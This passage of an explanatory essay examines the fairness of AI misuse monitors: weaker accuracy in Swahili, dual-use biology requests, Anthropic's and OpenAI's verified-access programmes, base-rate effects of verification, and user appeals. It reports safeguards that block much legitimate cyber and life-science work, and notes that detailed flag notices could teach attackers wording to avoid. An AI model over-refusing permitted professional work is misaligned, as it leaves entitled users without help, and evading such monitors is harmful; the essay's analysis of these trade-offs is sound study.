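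According to Wisniak, the gaps exist because developers of multilingual models have to balance performance across languages and may favour those spoken in wealthier markets. The UN human rights office has warned that poor performance in neglected languages can be a form of discrimination. If so, a company may wrong Swahili speakers when it decides which languages to collect data for, before anyone sets a threshold.

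### Better monitors and their limits

Moving a cut-off mainly changes who is harmed by a monitor's errors, so it is better to make the monitor more accurate where possible. If better training data raised the separation between the Swahili curves from 2 to 2.6 standard deviations, the operator could cut false alarms from 1.5% to 1% and misses from 57% to 39% at the same time. Where a gap comes from poor accuracy, as it does here, improving accuracy should take priority over setting language-specific cut-offs.

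In biology, reading a request more carefully will not always reveal whether the sender means harm. Anthropic points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A vaccine researcher and an attacker could send identical requests, so the operator needs evidence beyond the text to tell them apart, such as who is asking.

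### Verified access

Anthropic had begun exempting some users from its classifiers by May 2025. It said at the time that it vetted them manually, checking their organisation's legitimacy, their compliance with its policies and their information security. It now runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, which give approved professionals looser safeguards in their own field. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work".

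Loosening safeguards for verified users does not necessarily raise the effective threshold. Suppose users send 10,000 dual-use requests, 10 of which come from people planning harm, and most professionals then verify their identity.

| Users | Requests | From people planning harm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before verification | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Verified users | 8,000 | 1 | about 0.01% |
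| Everyone else | 2,000 | 9 | 0.45% |

With an effective threshold of 0.05%, the monitor would block all 10,000 requests before verification and 2,000 afterwards. It applies the same threshold to both groups but has different evidence about each.

This leaves the remaining harmless users worse off. A request from their group is now four and a half times as likely, on average, to come from someone planning harm, only because other honest users have left. If the operator responds by tightening the general safeguards, the harmless users who remain will be even worse off. The fairness of verification therefore depends heavily on whether honest people can pass it.

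According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the programme has three tiers:

| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
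| Specialized Access | Testing critical infrastructure such as power grids | Organisations | None |

The process can be quick. A security researcher who writes for the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) described being blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon, under an earlier version of the programme. The process is a serious obstacle for others. Independent researchers cannot get beyond the lowest tier, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without the usual accreditations needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. The programme also excludes users of the free plan.

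Individual applicants need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept digital or temporary paper IDs, student cards or employee badges. A contractor, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can access them when necessary, such as to review an appeal. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse, which may be a problem for firms whose clients expect confidentiality. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

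Some grounds for refusal have little to do with an applicant's conduct. Anthropic considers the legal environment in which an organisation operates and the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These precautions may be sensible, but an honest firm could lose access because of its country's laws. Anthropic would then be using a threshold based on who the user is to relax one based on subject.

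Biologists have waited longer for access. In August 2026, Anthropic was still setting up an access programme with the US government. Its Life Sciences Verification Program has since opened the company's top-tier Mythos models to verified professionals. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is limited to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims, and those without an eligible institution still face that friction.

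Verification is also only limited evidence of good intentions. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, which Anthropic disclosed in September, of scientists using Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Five cases do not show how common such work is among scientists, but they are a reason to keep monitoring verified users, as Anthropic does. Anthropic also prohibits some activities in every tier, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data.

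None of this helps Swahili speakers, because proof of identity would not make the monitor understand Swahili better.

### Notice and appeal

A common proposal is to tell users when a monitor has flagged them and let them object. One New Jersey bill would let employees contest adverse decisions made by an automated tool and obtain written reasons, which ordinary American employment law does not guarantee. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* concludes that such rights can correct individual mistakes but are poorly suited to bias across a whole system.

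In the biology example, the monitor flags about 1,000 harmless sessions. If one in 20 affected users appeals and every appeal succeeds, 950 wrongful flags remain. People who have little time or don't share a language with the company's staff are probably less likely to appeal. A user whose appeal succeeds after three days may already have missed their deadline. Detailed notices can also help attackers learn which wording to avoid.

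Appeals may still help an operator notice bias. The Harvard chapter suggests that a company whose staff know about a bias will find it harder to argue in court that it had no better alternative, since it could have adjusted the system. If appeals from Swahili speakers succeed unusually often, the operator should audit how the monitor handles Swahili and fix the problem for everyone affected, including people who never complained.
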